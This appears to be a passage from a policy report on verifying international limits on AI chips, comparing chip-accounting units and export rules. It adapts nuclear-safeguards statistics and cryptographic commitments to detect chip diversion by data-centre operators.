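The bureau anticipated that operators might divide a customer's computing between sites. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", meaning facilities connected to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. If a restricted company rents 750 H100s at each of seven sites, each site supplies 11,874,000 TPP, just below the limit, and the chips need no licence under this control unless the sites are linked. If they are linked, the 5,250 chips are counted together and supply about 83 million TPP, almost seven times the limit.

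This fits the danger that Scher and Thiergart describe, in which a developer combines several small holdings for one training run, because the developer would have to connect the sites. It also makes the network part of the accounting unit. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that firms with several sites assess whether to separate the computing that serves restricted customers from the rest. A firm could do that for honest reasons, but a verifier would then need to confirm that the separation was real and that nobody could undo it by changing settings.

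Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer find that the rule is unclear about whether to combine the computing power rented by separate customers. If three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s from the same data centre, each uses about 4.7 million TPP and together they use 14.2 million. Combining such customers' totals could mean that a data centre with many small Chinese customers needs a licence.

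An older American control instead uses a test based on shares of computing. According to Holland & Knight, the bureau now interprets it as covering chips bought for a data centre in which a restricted company is the exclusive or main remote user, with more than 50 per cent of the computing. Suppose such a company uses 200 of the 300 H100s in one building, which is 67 per cent of the computing but only 3.2 million TPP. If the operator can count that building and an identical one next door, where the company uses no chips, as a single data centre, the share falls to 33 per cent. Counting more chips together can therefore bring a company below a fixed share, even though it makes a fixed threshold for total computing easier to exceed. An agreement that used both tests would need one definition of a data centre for both, because operators would otherwise draw its boundary to suit whichever test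 they risked failing.

#### What firms have to report

The rule creates records and reports for particular transactions but does not require every data centre to declare its hardware. Exports of the controlled chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. Exporters that use this exclusion must send the bureau monthly reports. According to National Law Review (2026), these must include the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any further end users, the product, its total processing performance, the quantity and the date.

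These reports give details of hardware types, customers and time, but do not cover halls or racks. A competitor would learn a lot from them, including how quickly an American cloud firm was expanding in Malaysia and with which chips. Firms have a strong incentive to disclose this information because the government requires it from those that want to avoid a licence.

A supplier that relies on another exclusion, for systems that only recommend products or content, must also file details of the customer, the aggregate TPP and the checks it made, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Katten advises operators to track the computing they allocate to each customer group across linked sites, and to include audit rights in their contracts. If operators follow this advice, they will build up the customer-level records that a verifier would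 need to detect in-place diversion, though for reasons unrelated to a treaty.

#### A threshold that shrinks

Because the threshold is fixed in total processing performance (TPP), it corresponds to fewer chips as chips get faster. It equals 758 H100s, 334 B200s or 223 B300s, according to the National Law Review. If the hypothetical campus used B300s, the threshold would be a little over three racks, or 0.22 per cent of its chips.

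If an agreement used the same threshold to define a significant loss of hardware, inspectors would have to check much more closely. With an error of 1 per cent, the largest unit in which they could reliably detect the loss would fall from about 22,800 chips to 6,800, less than half a hall. A check of one hall would have only a 46 per cent chance of revealing that 223 chips were missing. If the operator emptied whole racks, inspectors would have to open 738 of the 1,400 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding an empty one, compared with 333 for a loss of 750 chips. An operator satisfied with hall-level declarations today might therefore face requests for much finer ones after two generations of chips, unless the parties revised the threshold. The case for revising it depends on whether the danger lies in the absolute amount of computing, which TPP tracks, or in a fixed share of the best available.

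The American rule may change. It took effect while the bureau was still accepting comments, until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that industry comment on the threshold and the method of aggregation. The rule is also one-sided, as a state's interests would suggest. National Law Review notes that it does not cover chips installed inside the United States, so American officials can learn about customers abroad without opening American data centres to anyone.

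### Malaysia and its unknown customers

Malaysia, one of the main places where Chinese companies are suspected of getting access to American chips, has begun to plan its own disclosure rules. Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reported on 12 November that firms applying to build data centres would have to disclose who operates them, where they are and how many graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common type of AI chip) the firms import. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government wanted to keep restricted chips in Malaysia for domestic use. The planned law would also require data centres to disclose how much electricity they use, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026).

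To know how many chips a site should hold, the ministry needs to know how many have left as well as how many were imported. Malaysia has controlled the export and transit of American AI chips since July 2025, so it may be able to combine import and export figures. Electricity use would then provide a rough check, since it gives only an uncertain estimate of chip numbers. Together these figures could expose a large shipment that entered Malaysia and disappeared. They would not show whether a Chinese company was renting chips in a Malaysian data centre, which is the practice the new American rule addresses.

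The ministry would need customer data for that. Johari said that it did not yet have details from operators about their customers based in China and was still collecting them. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, called this understandable, according to The Straits Times, because Malaysia had not previously required operators to disclose their customers and confidentiality agreements bound most operators. He added that colocation operators might know little about who ultimately used the computing. Even a cooperative colocation operator might therefore have nothing useful to declare, and a law that applied only to such operators would miss some users.

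Data centres that already supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get an American licence, while Malaysia's Digital Ministry expects to present its data centre bill to Parliament sometime in 2027. Some operators may therefore have to tell their American suppliers about their customers before Malaysian law requires them to tell their own government.

Tan recommended a secure and confidential reporting system so that the authorities could identify the affected sites without exposing commercial information. The caution is due to the amount of money involved. In the first nine months of 2026, Malaysia approved RM123.5 billion (about S$38.5 billion) of investment in data centres, which was 35.2 per cent of all the investment it approved.

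Malaysia will also ask data centres to declare only the GPUs subject to American export controls, according to Johari. This is enough to reassure Washington and saves operators some work. But an agreement that restricted AI chips of every origin could not rely on these declarations for a full count, because an operator could replace declared American chips with undeclared Chinese ones and have more computing power than it declared.

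### Collecting by site, publishing in aggregate

The European Union's reporting rules use a larger unit, the individual data centre, and serve a less contentious purpose. The 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report on matters such as energy use, water use and waste heat. The information goes into a European database that the public can see only in aggregate. The directive also protects trade secrets.

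At 2.04 kilowatts per chip, a site with about 245 B300s would reach the reporting threshold, so the scheme covers fairly small AI data centres. It does not require an inventory of AI chips, since officials can study energy efficiency without one. A verifier could use the power figure to decide which sites to visit, but an annual report would miss chips that were gone for only part of the year.

Giving exact figures to officials and publishing only a national total meets part of the operators' objection. Officials need the exact figures to compare sites, while a total is enough for the public. In a country with one very large data centre and a few small ones, however, the national total would fail the p% rule, because it would be close to the large centre's own figure.

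In September 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed collecting information by cluster. American firms would report quarterly if they trained very large AI models or acquired very large computing clusters, or planned to do either within six months. A cluster would qualify if its machines were joined by a network faster than 300 gigabits a second and could together perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second for AI training, which is the capacity of about 50,500 H100s, counting eight-bit operations.

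On the hypothetical campus, the duty to report would depend on whether fast links connected the halls. One hall of 14,400 B300s can perform about 7.1 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, which is below the reporting threshold. Two linked halls would reach 1.4 × 10²⁰, and the operator would have to report them. A firm with seven unconnected halls would own almost five times the threshold capacity and report nothing. The threshold made sense for a rule about the ability to train one very large model, but it would have left large gaps in a record of who owned how much hardware. Reporting plans was more sensitive than reporting existing machines, because it would have told the government about a firm's expansion up to six months ahead.

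President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, and the bureau never put the proposal into effect. It is therefore unknown whether the bureau would have shortened the list of questions or required fewer reports to satisfy firms.

### Treaty proposals that follow the chips

National rules can start from sites or customers because a government can also use police, courts and tax records. Treaty drafters have to plan for a state that hides whole sites, which is why Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips. Suppose a state has obtained a million chips from known factories and inspectors can find 940,000 at its declared sites. The state then has to explain where the other 60,000 are. If the accounts started from a list of data centres instead, every declared site could match its declaration while the 60,000 sat in an unlisted building.

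This approach depends on accurate starting figures. Epoch AI had linked 15.7 million of 20.2 million leading chips to a company, so a verifier would have to find the other 4.5 million or accept them as missing before the accounting could begin. Chip makers' records would help, but they may end at the first buyer. The approach also requires tracking each chip by serial number, the most detailed unit of accounting, and so gives up the most confidentiality. But it need not reveal what a chip does or who rents it, since the verifier mainly has to confirm that the chip still exists and where it is.

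Classified sites are the hardest case for any system based on location, because the address may be secret. A chip account partly solves this problem. In the same example, the state could acknowledge that the missing 60,000 chips are in classified use without saying where. If 750 more disappeared from civilian data centres, the state would have to report that the classified pool had grown to 60,750 or admit that it could not account for them. The verifier could thus limit the size of the pool without entering its buildings, if the government bought the chips through traceable channels.

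Limiting the size of the pool does not control how the state uses it. How serious this is depends on the agreement's limit on training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. At 40 per cent of peak speed, a classified pool of only 10,000 H100s would pass that limit in about 35 hours. If the limit were 10²⁷ operations, the same pool would need four years, and other states might tolerate the pool. An exemption for the armed forces would therefore wreck some agreements but not others.

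The low limit on training also explains why the MIRI draft covers any cluster larger than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would need about two and a half years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so smaller clusters are of little use for a forbidden run unless someone combines them. The table compares this cluster threshold with those in the other schemes.

| Scheme | What it counts | Where the duty begins, in H100s |
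|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft agreement (2025) | A cluster of chips | More than 16 |
| EU energy reporting | IT power at one site | About 500 |
| US rule of November 2026 | Computing supplied to restricted companies, across linked sites | 758 |
| US proposal of 2024 | Machines joined by a fast network | About 50,500 |

The figure for the EU is approximate because its threshold is in kilowatts. It assumes about one kilowatt for each H100.

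The MIRI draft would impose duties on far more owners than the others, including universities and small firms that have never had a reason to disclose their hardware. An owner could still try to avoid these duties by keeping 750 chips in 50 separate groups of 15, each too small to be covered. The groups would be inconvenient to use together, and connecting them would create a covered cluster, but inspectors who looked only at declared clusters would not know the groups existed. Tracking chips from the factory would help inspectors detect them, since a buyer who had received 750 chips could not plausibly claim to own only 15.

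The draft would also have states gather the covered clusters into monitored facilities. This goes well beyond disclosure, because owners would lose control over where they keep their machines. But it might protect some small owners' figures, if enough of them shared a building for its total to conceal what each one held. An owner with most of the chips in the building would get little of this protection. Governments would need fewer inspectors if there were fewer, larger sites, but a saboteur would also have fewer places to attack.

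## Accounts nested at several levels

An operator may refuse to give a foreign verifier a separate figure for each hall, while the verifier cannot reliably detect the loss of 750 chips from a campus total. No single accounting unit then suits both, but nested accounting would remove the need to agree on one. The operator's hardware appears in accounts at several levels, and each higher total must equal the sum of the accounts below it. Different readers see different levels. The foreign verifier would normally see only the campus total, but could ask for the hall figures, and then the rack figures, if something was wrong with that total.

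### A tree of accounts

The accounts form a tree in which rack accounts add up to hall accounts, hall accounts to campus accounts, and campus accounts to a national total. The invented campus has 1,400 rack accounts, seven hall accounts and one campus account. These accounts could be divided among readers as follows.

| Account | Who keeps it | Who sees it every month | Who else sees it after a discrepancy |
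|---|---|---|---|
| Rack, with serial numbers | Operator | Operator | National authority and foreign verifier, for one hall at a time |
| Hall | Operator | National authority | Foreign verifier |
| Campus | National authority | Foreign verifier | Nobody |
| National total | National authority | All parties to the agreement | Nobody |

Nuclear accounting already has a similar structure, with a national authority between the plant operators and the international inspectors. Under the IAEA handbook, a state may subdivide a material balance area for its own purposes, as long as the measuring points on the outer boundary stay the same. The IAEA receives no report when material moves within the area. Similarly, a transfer of chips from hall 3 to hall 5 would appear in the national authority's accounts but not in the foreign verifier's. The chip version would disclose less, though, because the IAEA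 also receives a list of every batch.

The tree does not protect a tenant that has a whole campus to itself, because the foreign verifier still sees the campus total.

A campus should probably have one more account, for its storeroom, because chips waiting for repair would otherwise look like chips missing from a hall. The handbook suggests a similar division for a nuclear fuel plant, with a feed store, a process area and a product store, so that large idle stocks do not make the balance of the process area less clear.

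### Rules for keeping the accounts

All the accounts must refer to the same moment, such as midnight on the last day of the month, and every total must equal the sum of its parts. Rounding makes the sums impossible to check. If the operator rounded to the nearest thousand, seven halls declared at 14,000 chips each would add up to 98,000, while the campus total would round to 101,000. The gap of 3,000 is four times the diversion in the example. The IAEA lets states enter a "rounding adjustment" to make such figures agree, but chips come in whole numbers, so an agreement could ban rounding in accounts below the national total.

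The sending and receiving campuses must both record a transfer, with the same serial numbers. If an operator reports sending 750 chips to another declared campus and that campus reports no arrival, the verifier can see the mismatch from the two campus accounts alone. This rule makes it hard to remove diverted chips from the accounts, because someone at the receiving campus has to sign for them. Scrapping needs a similar rule, with an outside witness. An operator that diverts chips will therefore usually have to leave them on its books, which will then show more chips than the building contains.

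Verifiers also have to carry the declared number of chips forward from one period to the next. In nuclear accounting, each new period starts from the last physical inventory, which for loose material is itself a measurement. If a verifier of chips started each month from a meter reading in the same way, an operator could remove about 62 chips a month from one hall, and each of the 12 monthly gaps would be less than half the standard error of 144 chips. If the declared figure carries forward instead, the gap grows to about 750 chips by the end of the year. Only a full count should replace the declared figure, and only after the operator has explained any shortage.

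A discrepancy at one level allows inspectors to examine the level below, but they should ask for an explanation first. Baker and colleagues describe a series of steps that starts with a request for clarification and moves on to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks and, in extreme cases, a demand to switch off some or all of the computers. They note that arms control specialists have found standing commissions of experts useful for the early steps.

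The parties also need to agree on when a discrepancy counts as resolved. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a nuclear plant may treat an alarm as resolved if a clerical or computing error clearly caused it, if the plant finds another specific cause, or if it shows that no material is missing. If the plant doesn't resolve the alarm within the time limit, it must then telephone the regulator, normally within 24 hours. A similar rule for chips would stop an operator from explaining discrepancies month after month as probable repairs.

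The online edition of the same code, eCFR, also requires a plant to suspend the related processing after an apparent sudden loss above a set size, unless suspending it would make the alarm harder to resolve. A milder measure might be enough for a data hall. The operator could keep the computers running but let no hardware in or out until inspectors had counted the racks.

### From campus to hall to rack

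Suppose the operator takes 750 chips from hall 3 by emptying ten racks and removing 30 chips from an eleventh, but still declares 100,800. Sealed meters estimate the number of chips in each of the seven halls, with independent standard errors of 1 per cent, and send the foreign verifier only the sum. The standard error of the sum is 381 chips, so a test with a 5 per cent false alarm rate raises an alarm when the sum is at least 627 chips below the declared total.

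That month the sum is 99,950. The operator cannot explain the gap of 850 chips, so the verifier is allowed to see the hall figures. In six halls the gaps are no larger than 130 chips either way. In hall 3 the gap is 810, far above the alarm level of 237 for one hall. Inspectors then open racks in hall 3 at random, up to the 47 needed for a 95 per cent chance of detection. They find an empty rack and then count all 200 racks.

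| Account | Declared | Measured or counted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus | 100,800 | 99,950 | 850 |
| Hall 3 | 14,400 | 13,590 | 810 |
| Ten racks in hall 3 | 720 | 0 | 720 |
| One more rack in hall 3 | 72 | 42 | 30 |
| The other 189 racks in hall 3 | 13,608 | 13,608 | 0 |

The gap shrinks from 850 to 810 to exactly 750 as counting replaces measurement. The rack accounts also list the serial numbers of the missing chips, so the operator has to say where those particular chips are. The verifier has seen seven hall totals and the contents of one hall, but not the contents of the other 1,200 racks.

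The investigation might not have started that month, because the chance that 750 missing chips would trigger the campus alarm was 63 per cent. If one fault had affected all the meters, the error would have been 1,008 chips and the chance only 18 per cent. The design therefore relies heavily on the national authority, which sees every hall and would almost certainly notice the loss from hall 3.

### How many false alarms?

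The national authority would run seven hall tests a month, or 84 a year. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the authority should expect 84 × 0.05 = 4.2 false alarms a year on a campus where nothing is missing. If inspectors open 47 racks after each alarm, they would open about 200 racks a year unnecessarily.

To reduce the chance of any false alarm in the whole year to 5 per cent, each test can have only a tiny chance, a, of a false alarm:

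1 − (1 − a)⁸⁴ = 0.05, so a ≈ 0.00061.

A test this strict has an alarm threshold of 3.23 standard errors instead of 1.645. For the test to detect a loss 95 per cent of the time, the loss must be 1.645 standard errors above that threshold, as in the calculation of the 3.3σ limit. The smallest reliably detectable loss in one hall is then (3.23 + 1.645) × 144, or about 700 chips.

The US nuclear rules in the eCFR provide another possible threshold. Plants must investigate differences that exceed both three standard deviations and 25 grams. The table applies the three-standard-deviation test to the halls.

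| Alarm rule for each hall | Gap that raises the alarm | False alarms a year | Smallest loss detected 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% in each test | 237 chips | 4.2 | About 475 chips |
| Three standard errors | 432 chips | 0.11 | About 670 chips |
| 5% in the whole year | 466 chips | 0.05 | About 700 chips |

All three rules can detect 750 chips taken from one hall. Strict testing cuts the false alarms by a factor of about 80 while raising the detection limit by less than half. But detecting 750 chips depends on the 1 per cent error. With an error of 5 per cent, which is more realistic for power readings alone, the strictest rule would have a limit of about 3,500 chips.

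The effect of the 5 per cent false-alarm rate also depends on whether it covers one campus or a whole country. A state with 50 such campuses would run 4,200 hall tests a year. Keeping the national chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent would raise the limit in each hall to about 845 chips, so the diversion of 750 chips could go undetected. The parties would do better to set the rate for each campus and accept two or three false alarms a year nationwide.

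### What subdivision costs

*Tritium Accountancy and Unmeasurable Inventories in Fusion Reactors* (Avenhaus and Spannagel, 1997) explains why testing more units does not generally reveal more. It considers a plant that has to account for tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and assumes that any loss follows the pattern that is hardest to detect. For a fixed rate of false alarms, one balance for the whole plant over the whole period then gives the best chance of detection. Dividing the plant into areas helps to locate a loss, and dividing the year into months helps to find it sooner, but both usually reduce the overall chance of finding it, though the paper allows for exceptions in special cases.

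The table shows the effect for the invented campus. It assumes one round of testing, a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm across the whole round, and errors that are unrelated to each other.

| Where the 750 chips are missing | One test of the campus total | Seven hall tests |
|---|---|---|
| All from one hall | 63% | 99.7% |
| About 107 from each hall | 63% | 27% |

When the operator spreads the loss across the seven halls, the small losses add up in the campus total while the errors partly cancel. Separate hall tests lack this advantage. An operator who knew that the authority tested only halls would spread the loss and face a 27 per cent chance of detection. The campus test guarantees a higher chance, but it is much worse than the hall tests at finding a loss concentrated in one hall.

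Nested accounts let the authority look for both losses concentrated in one hall and losses spread across several. Suppose it tests the campus total and every hall each month, and divides its 5 per cent yearly allowance of false alarms equally between the two levels. This raises the limit for one hall only from about 700 chips to 730, and the authority can still use the campus test to look for spread losses.

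Only so many tests are worth adding. Avenhaus, Beedgen and Silling­schegg (1985), in *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material*, compared several procedures on a model plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel. They found that none was best in all circumstances and warned against running all of them at once, because the false alarms would get out of control.

### A national authority on the operator's side

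The most serious weakness is collusion. If the national authority wants the diversion to succeed, it can pass on a campus total of 100,800 and ignore the alarm in hall 3. It can also invent hall figures that add up to that total. Agreement between accounts shows only that the figures are consistent, and the rule that a discrepancy opens the level below has no effect if the authority never reports one.

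The IAEA handbook recommends that the national authority be separate from any body that promotes the nuclear industry, and says the agency considers the authority's independence when deciding how intensively to inspect. A trade ministry that is also trying to attract data centres would be a poor choice to run the chip accounts. Formal separation would help little, though, if the government itself had ordered the diversion.

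A better reply is to let the foreign verifier open some halls without waiting for a discrepancy. If it picks one of the seven at random each month and measures it at short notice, it has an 84 per cent chance of picking hall 3 at least once in a year. Measuring that hall would almost certainly reveal the 750 missing chips. The operator would have to accept the verifier seeing each hall's figure once or twice a year, but the figures would not arrive on a schedule that let a competitor follow every installation.

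Records from abroad also help, because a national authority cannot rewrite a foreign manufacturer's shipping list or the arrival records of a campus in another country. They help less against a state that makes its own chips.

Interviews with employees are another check. Baker and colleagues suggest that a state could regularly send relevant staff on short private visits to an office secured by the verifier. If all the visits are the same length, nobody can tell who reported something. The verifier could ask technicians whether the declared figures for a hall match what they see there. Eleven racks without their chips would be hard to hide from the people who maintain them, but Baker and colleagues are unsure how well this would work against a state that chose loyal staff and told each of them very little.

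### Losses too small to raise an alarm

An operator can also take so little from each unit that no account looks wrong. The US nuclear rules require plants to check their test results for trends as well as single large gaps, and Page's test is a simple way to detect trends. As Sandia National Laboratories' *Page's trend test* explains, the tester adds each new gap to a running score, subtracts a fixed allowance, and resets the score to zero whenever it would go negative. The test raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. As a rule of thumb, testers often set the allowance at half the loss they want to detect.

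The allowance for the campus total would be 375 chips. With a threshold of 750, the chance of a false alarm would be roughly 5 per cent a year. If the operator took 107 chips from each hall, the score would rise by about 375 a month and pass the threshold after about three months on average. The strict hall tests would have only a 42 per cent chance of catching this loss in a year.

These figures assume that each month's errors are unrelated to the previous month's. If the meters always read 400 chips too high, the 750 missing chips would appear as a gap of about 350, which is less than the allowance, and the score would never build up. Finding such faults requires occasional full counts.

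Spreading the loss over a whole country is harder to counter. Suppose a state takes 100 chips from each of its 50 campuses, or 5,000 in total. A test of one campus has about an 8 per cent chance of raising the alarm, compared with 5 per cent when nothing is missing. A test of the national total has a 58 per cent chance if the campuses' errors are unrelated, but almost no chance if the errors come from the same fault. Random sampling works better, because checking about 3,020 serial numbers across the country, or about 60 per campus, gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. Some chips would be missing because of repairs, so inspectors would have to follow up the gaps they found.

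Baker and colleagues also suggest that when the evidence is ambiguous, the other parties could impose a partial penalty, or impose a penalty with some probability. This would make a long series of small violations less attractive. It would also punish some honest states, and a government that expected this might not sign.

### Escalation as a cover for spying

If a discrepancy gives the foreign verifier access to a hall, a hostile verifier has a reason to find discrepancies. At 4.2 false alarms a year on each campus, it could expect to enter a hall 42 times in ten years without inventing any, and would probably see most of the halls. Under the strict rule, it could expect about one false alarm every 20 years. Strict tests therefore help keep the operator's secrets confidential, as well as saving inspectors time.

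The agreement could also fix the alarm levels in advance and give both sides a copy of every meter reading, so that the verifier could not simply claim to have seen a gap. When the verifier does open a hall, it needs to know how many chips are there and whether they are the declared ones, but not the tenants' names or the network plan. Baker and colleagues propose starting with yes-or-no checks and releasing more detail only if doubt remains. The national authority could, for example, first report which halls had failed, without giving their figures.

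An operator could abuse the protection of a yearly limit on openings. If the limit were four, the operator could use up all four openings in spring by causing harmless discrepancies, such as a misplaced delivery note or a few half-filled racks, and then divert chips in summer. Making openings slower and less revealing would be safer than capping their number.

Some risk would remain, because an intelligence service could learn something from any visit and might therefore welcome a genuine false alarm.

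### False entries in the racks

Every total in the tree depends on the rack accounts. If the operator removes the 750 chips but leaves their serial numbers in the records, the hall, campus and national totals will agree with one another, but each will be 750 too high. Avenhaus and colleagues compared statistical tests that assume the plant operator's data are not falsified, and they say that under ordinary safeguards an inspector would have to verify the data in some way.

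Later work combined the two tasks. *Verification of the near real time accountancy data* tests the ordinary balance together with the differences between the operator's measurements and the inspector's. On the invented campus, an operator could make the balance zero by reporting a false count of 100,800. But inspectors who opened 333 racks at random would on average find between two and three of the 11 empty ones. The shortage would then appear as a difference between the operator's count and the inspectors', so the inspectors should check both the balance and that difference.

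There is no comparable way to detect in-place diversion. A second tree of accounts, for computing time, would not be enough, because the hours would still add up if the operator recorded a forbidden job as idle time. Inspectors could not catch this by recounting, as they can with the chips in a rack, because the hours have already passed.

### One medium unit, delay or bands

The simplest alternative to nesting is to give the foreign verifier a monthly figure for each hall. This detects a removal at least as well as nesting, because the verifier can test each hall, and add the figures up to test the campus, without trusting the national authority. Nesting has an advantage only if the operator would show hall figures to its own government but not to a foreign verifier. Where operators accept sharing hall figures with a foreign verifier, an agreement should use those figures instead of nesting.

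The operator could also report the campus total at once and the hall figures six months or a year later. Old figures would be little help to a competitor trying to time a product launch, although they could still reveal the price in a three-year contract. Delayed figures would also suit a sensitive yearly test, since the best overall balance comes at the end of the period anyway. But according to *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy*, safeguards cannot have both the most sensitive and the most timely detection.

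The tolerable delay depends on what someone could do with the chips in the meantime. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 750 B300s could carry out 10²⁴ operations, the limit on training in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, in about eight days. Hall figures that arrived six months later would show the violation only months after it was complete. If the limit were 10²⁷ operations, the same chips would need about 21 years, and a delay of six months would hardly matter. For comparison, the US nuclear rules call for tests with at least a 95 per cent chance of detecting a sudden loss of five kilograms, weighted by type of material, within three working days for the most sensitive category.

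Reporting in bands works badly when accounts are nested. Suppose the operator reports each of the campus's seven halls in bands of 500 chips, so that a full hall is "14,000 to 14,500". It could remove 400 chips from every hall, or 2,800 in all, and still report the same bands. The totals would no longer be a useful check, because seven such bands fix the campus total only to within 3,500 chips. If an agreement uses bands at all, it should use them only above the levels at which the accounts have to agree.

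The next table shows, for each design, the chance that if all 750 chips are missing from one hall, a single round of checks by the foreign verifier raises an alarm over them. Each test has a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, and each hall has unrelated errors of 1 per cent.

| Design | What the foreign verifier sees each month | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| One exact figure for each hall | Seven figures | Over 99% |
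| Nested accounts | One campus total | 63%, or over 99% if an honest national authority tests the halls |
| Hall figures after a year | One campus total | 63% at first, over 99% a year later |
| Hall figures in bands of 500 | Seven bands | 78% |

The banded design does worse than exact hall figures because the verifier can compare its measurement only with the bottom of the band. Hall 3 actually holds 13,650 chips, which is 750 below the exact declared figure but only 350 below the bottom of the band, 14,000.

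Nesting can also be combined with delay. The national authority could see the hall figures at once, and the foreign verifier could receive them a year later even if no alarm had occurred. An authority that had covered up a loss would then have to produce a year of hall figures that matched the foreign verifier's stored meter readings. This would deter a cover-up only if the operator could not rewrite the figures during the year. A cryptographic method could fix them in advance, and could also prove that seven hall figures add up to the declared campus total without revealing the individual figures.

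## Sealed detailed records opened on challenge

An operator that keeps its rack-level records to itself can rewrite them when it learns that inspectors are coming. With two hours' notice, it could mark 11 empty racks as "out for repair". The operator couldn't do this if it had to lock in its records before knowing whether anyone would check them. Nuclear plants have worked this way since the 1990s, but their inspectors can read everything the operator files. Cryptography could let an operator lock in its records and still keep most of them secret from inspectors.

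### The IAEA's mailbox

The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a mailbox declaration as information on a plant's operations that the operator submits in near real time to a secure electronic mailbox. A fuel plant might report each day what it received, processed, made and shipped. Inspectors who arrive at short notice can check these entries, which do not replace the state's formal accounts.

Two researchers at Brookhaven, a US national laboratory, proposed the idea in 1984. The operator would irrevocably declare the contents of each uranium cylinder, then keep the cylinder on site for an agreed time so that an inspector arriving unannounced might pick it to check. Without the wait, a cylinder could leave an hour after the declaration with almost no chance of being checked.

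Sanborn and Lu, in *A Review of Existing Model of No-Notice Randomized Inspection*, describe the early trials. At a General Electric fuel plant in 1989 and 1990, inspectors came at random on two hours' notice but could not verify all the material that passed through, apparently in part because the plant had no mailbox. At a Westinghouse plant in 1993, the operator faxed its figures and also entered them in a tamper-indicating computer on site. The IAEA made eight random inspections in about six months. The trial largely succeeded, though a small percentage of items came and went too quickly for inspectors to check.

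Longer holding times let inspectors visit less often. Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006), in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, calculated combinations of holding time and visit frequency for an enrichment plant that would give at least a 50 per cent chance of detecting a diversion of 75 kilograms of uranium-235. Six visits a year required holding cylinders for 32 days, and 18 visits required 11 days. They thought both sides could accept 10 to 14 visits, which meant holding cylinders for 20 days with 10 visits and 14 days with 14 visits.

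Holding chips for inspection would disrupt an operator less than holding uranium. A uranium cylinder waiting for inspectors cannot go into the process, but a new rack can start running the day it arrives. A rack due to leave could keep running until its holding time ran out.

Random visits can also catch a temporary removal. If chips are away for T days of the year and inspectors make r visits on random days, the chance that at least one visit falls in the gap is

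1 − (1 − T/365)^r.

Suppose the operator of the invented campus lends out 750 chips for 60 days, leaving 11 racks empty. There is a 66 per cent chance that at least one of six visits falls within those 60 days. If inspectors open 333 racks on each visit, a visit in that period has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one empty rack, and the overall chance of detection is 64 per cent. Twelve such visits would raise it to 87 per cent.

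An ordinary mailbox would give the foreign verifier the contents of all 1,400 racks, which is what the operator wanted to avoid.

### An escrow for secret sites

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) describes a sealed declaration for a much more dangerous secret, a complete list of North Korea's nuclear sites. The United States wanted this list at the start of disarmament talks, but North Korea had reason to fear that it would serve as a list of targets if the talks collapsed. Under the proposed scheme, North Korea would write the complete list but hand over only a short code of 256 or 512 bits.

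The code comes from a hash function, the same tool that Shavit proposed for saved copies of AI models. Publishing a record's hash commits the declarer to that record, which is called a cryptographic commitment. If the declarer later shows the record, anyone can recompute the hash to check that it matches. For a 256-bit hash, working back to the record by brute force would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, and finding two records with the same hash would take about 2¹²⁸.

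Each record must also contain a random number. A rack on the invented campus holds between 0 and 72 chips, so without the random number a reader could hash all 73 possible counts and see which one matched.

If the state published a single hash of the whole list, it could only reveal everything or nothing. Philippe and colleagues therefore arrange the records as the leaves of a Merkle tree. Each node above the leaves holds the hash of the two values below it, and the state publishes only the top value, called the root. For North Korea, they assign a leaf to each of 151,200 grid points on the map. They expect 100 to 200 leaves to describe real sites, and the rest commit the state to having nothing at those points.

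The state then opens the tree in steps. Before an inspection, it shows the outer record for one site, which gives the type of facility, its coordinates and its status. The outer record also contains the hash of a second record, which the state can open later to show the numbers of warheads and missiles and the amounts of uranium and plutonium. Inspectors visit the site and compare it with the record, while the other sites stay hidden. Each record also includes a random number from the inspectors, which proves that the state prepared the record after receiving the number. For regular reports, the state would sign each new commitment together with a hash of the previous one, so it could not later deny or replace an old declaration.

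The scheme depends on the hash function staying secure. Researchers have produced two different PDF documents with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function. An operator that could do this with rack records could prepare two versions and open whichever suited it. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining two functions, one chosen by each side, so that the commitment holds as long as either function is secure.

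The design grew out of earlier work on nuclear warheads. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) noted that most states were still reluctant to make even a baseline declaration of their arsenals.

### Opening one rack out of 1,400

The invented campus would need a tree with 11 levels above the leaves, which has room for 2¹¹ = 2,048 records. Each month, the operator would send the verifier the root, a 32-byte code.

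If the verifier challenges rack 611, the operator shows that rack's record and 11 hashes, one from each level of the tree. The verifier hashes the record, combines the result with the first of the 11 hashes, hashes again, and repeats this with each remaining hash. The final result must match the root the verifier received at the start of the month. The 11 hashes take up 352 bytes and reveal nothing about what is in the other 1,399 racks.

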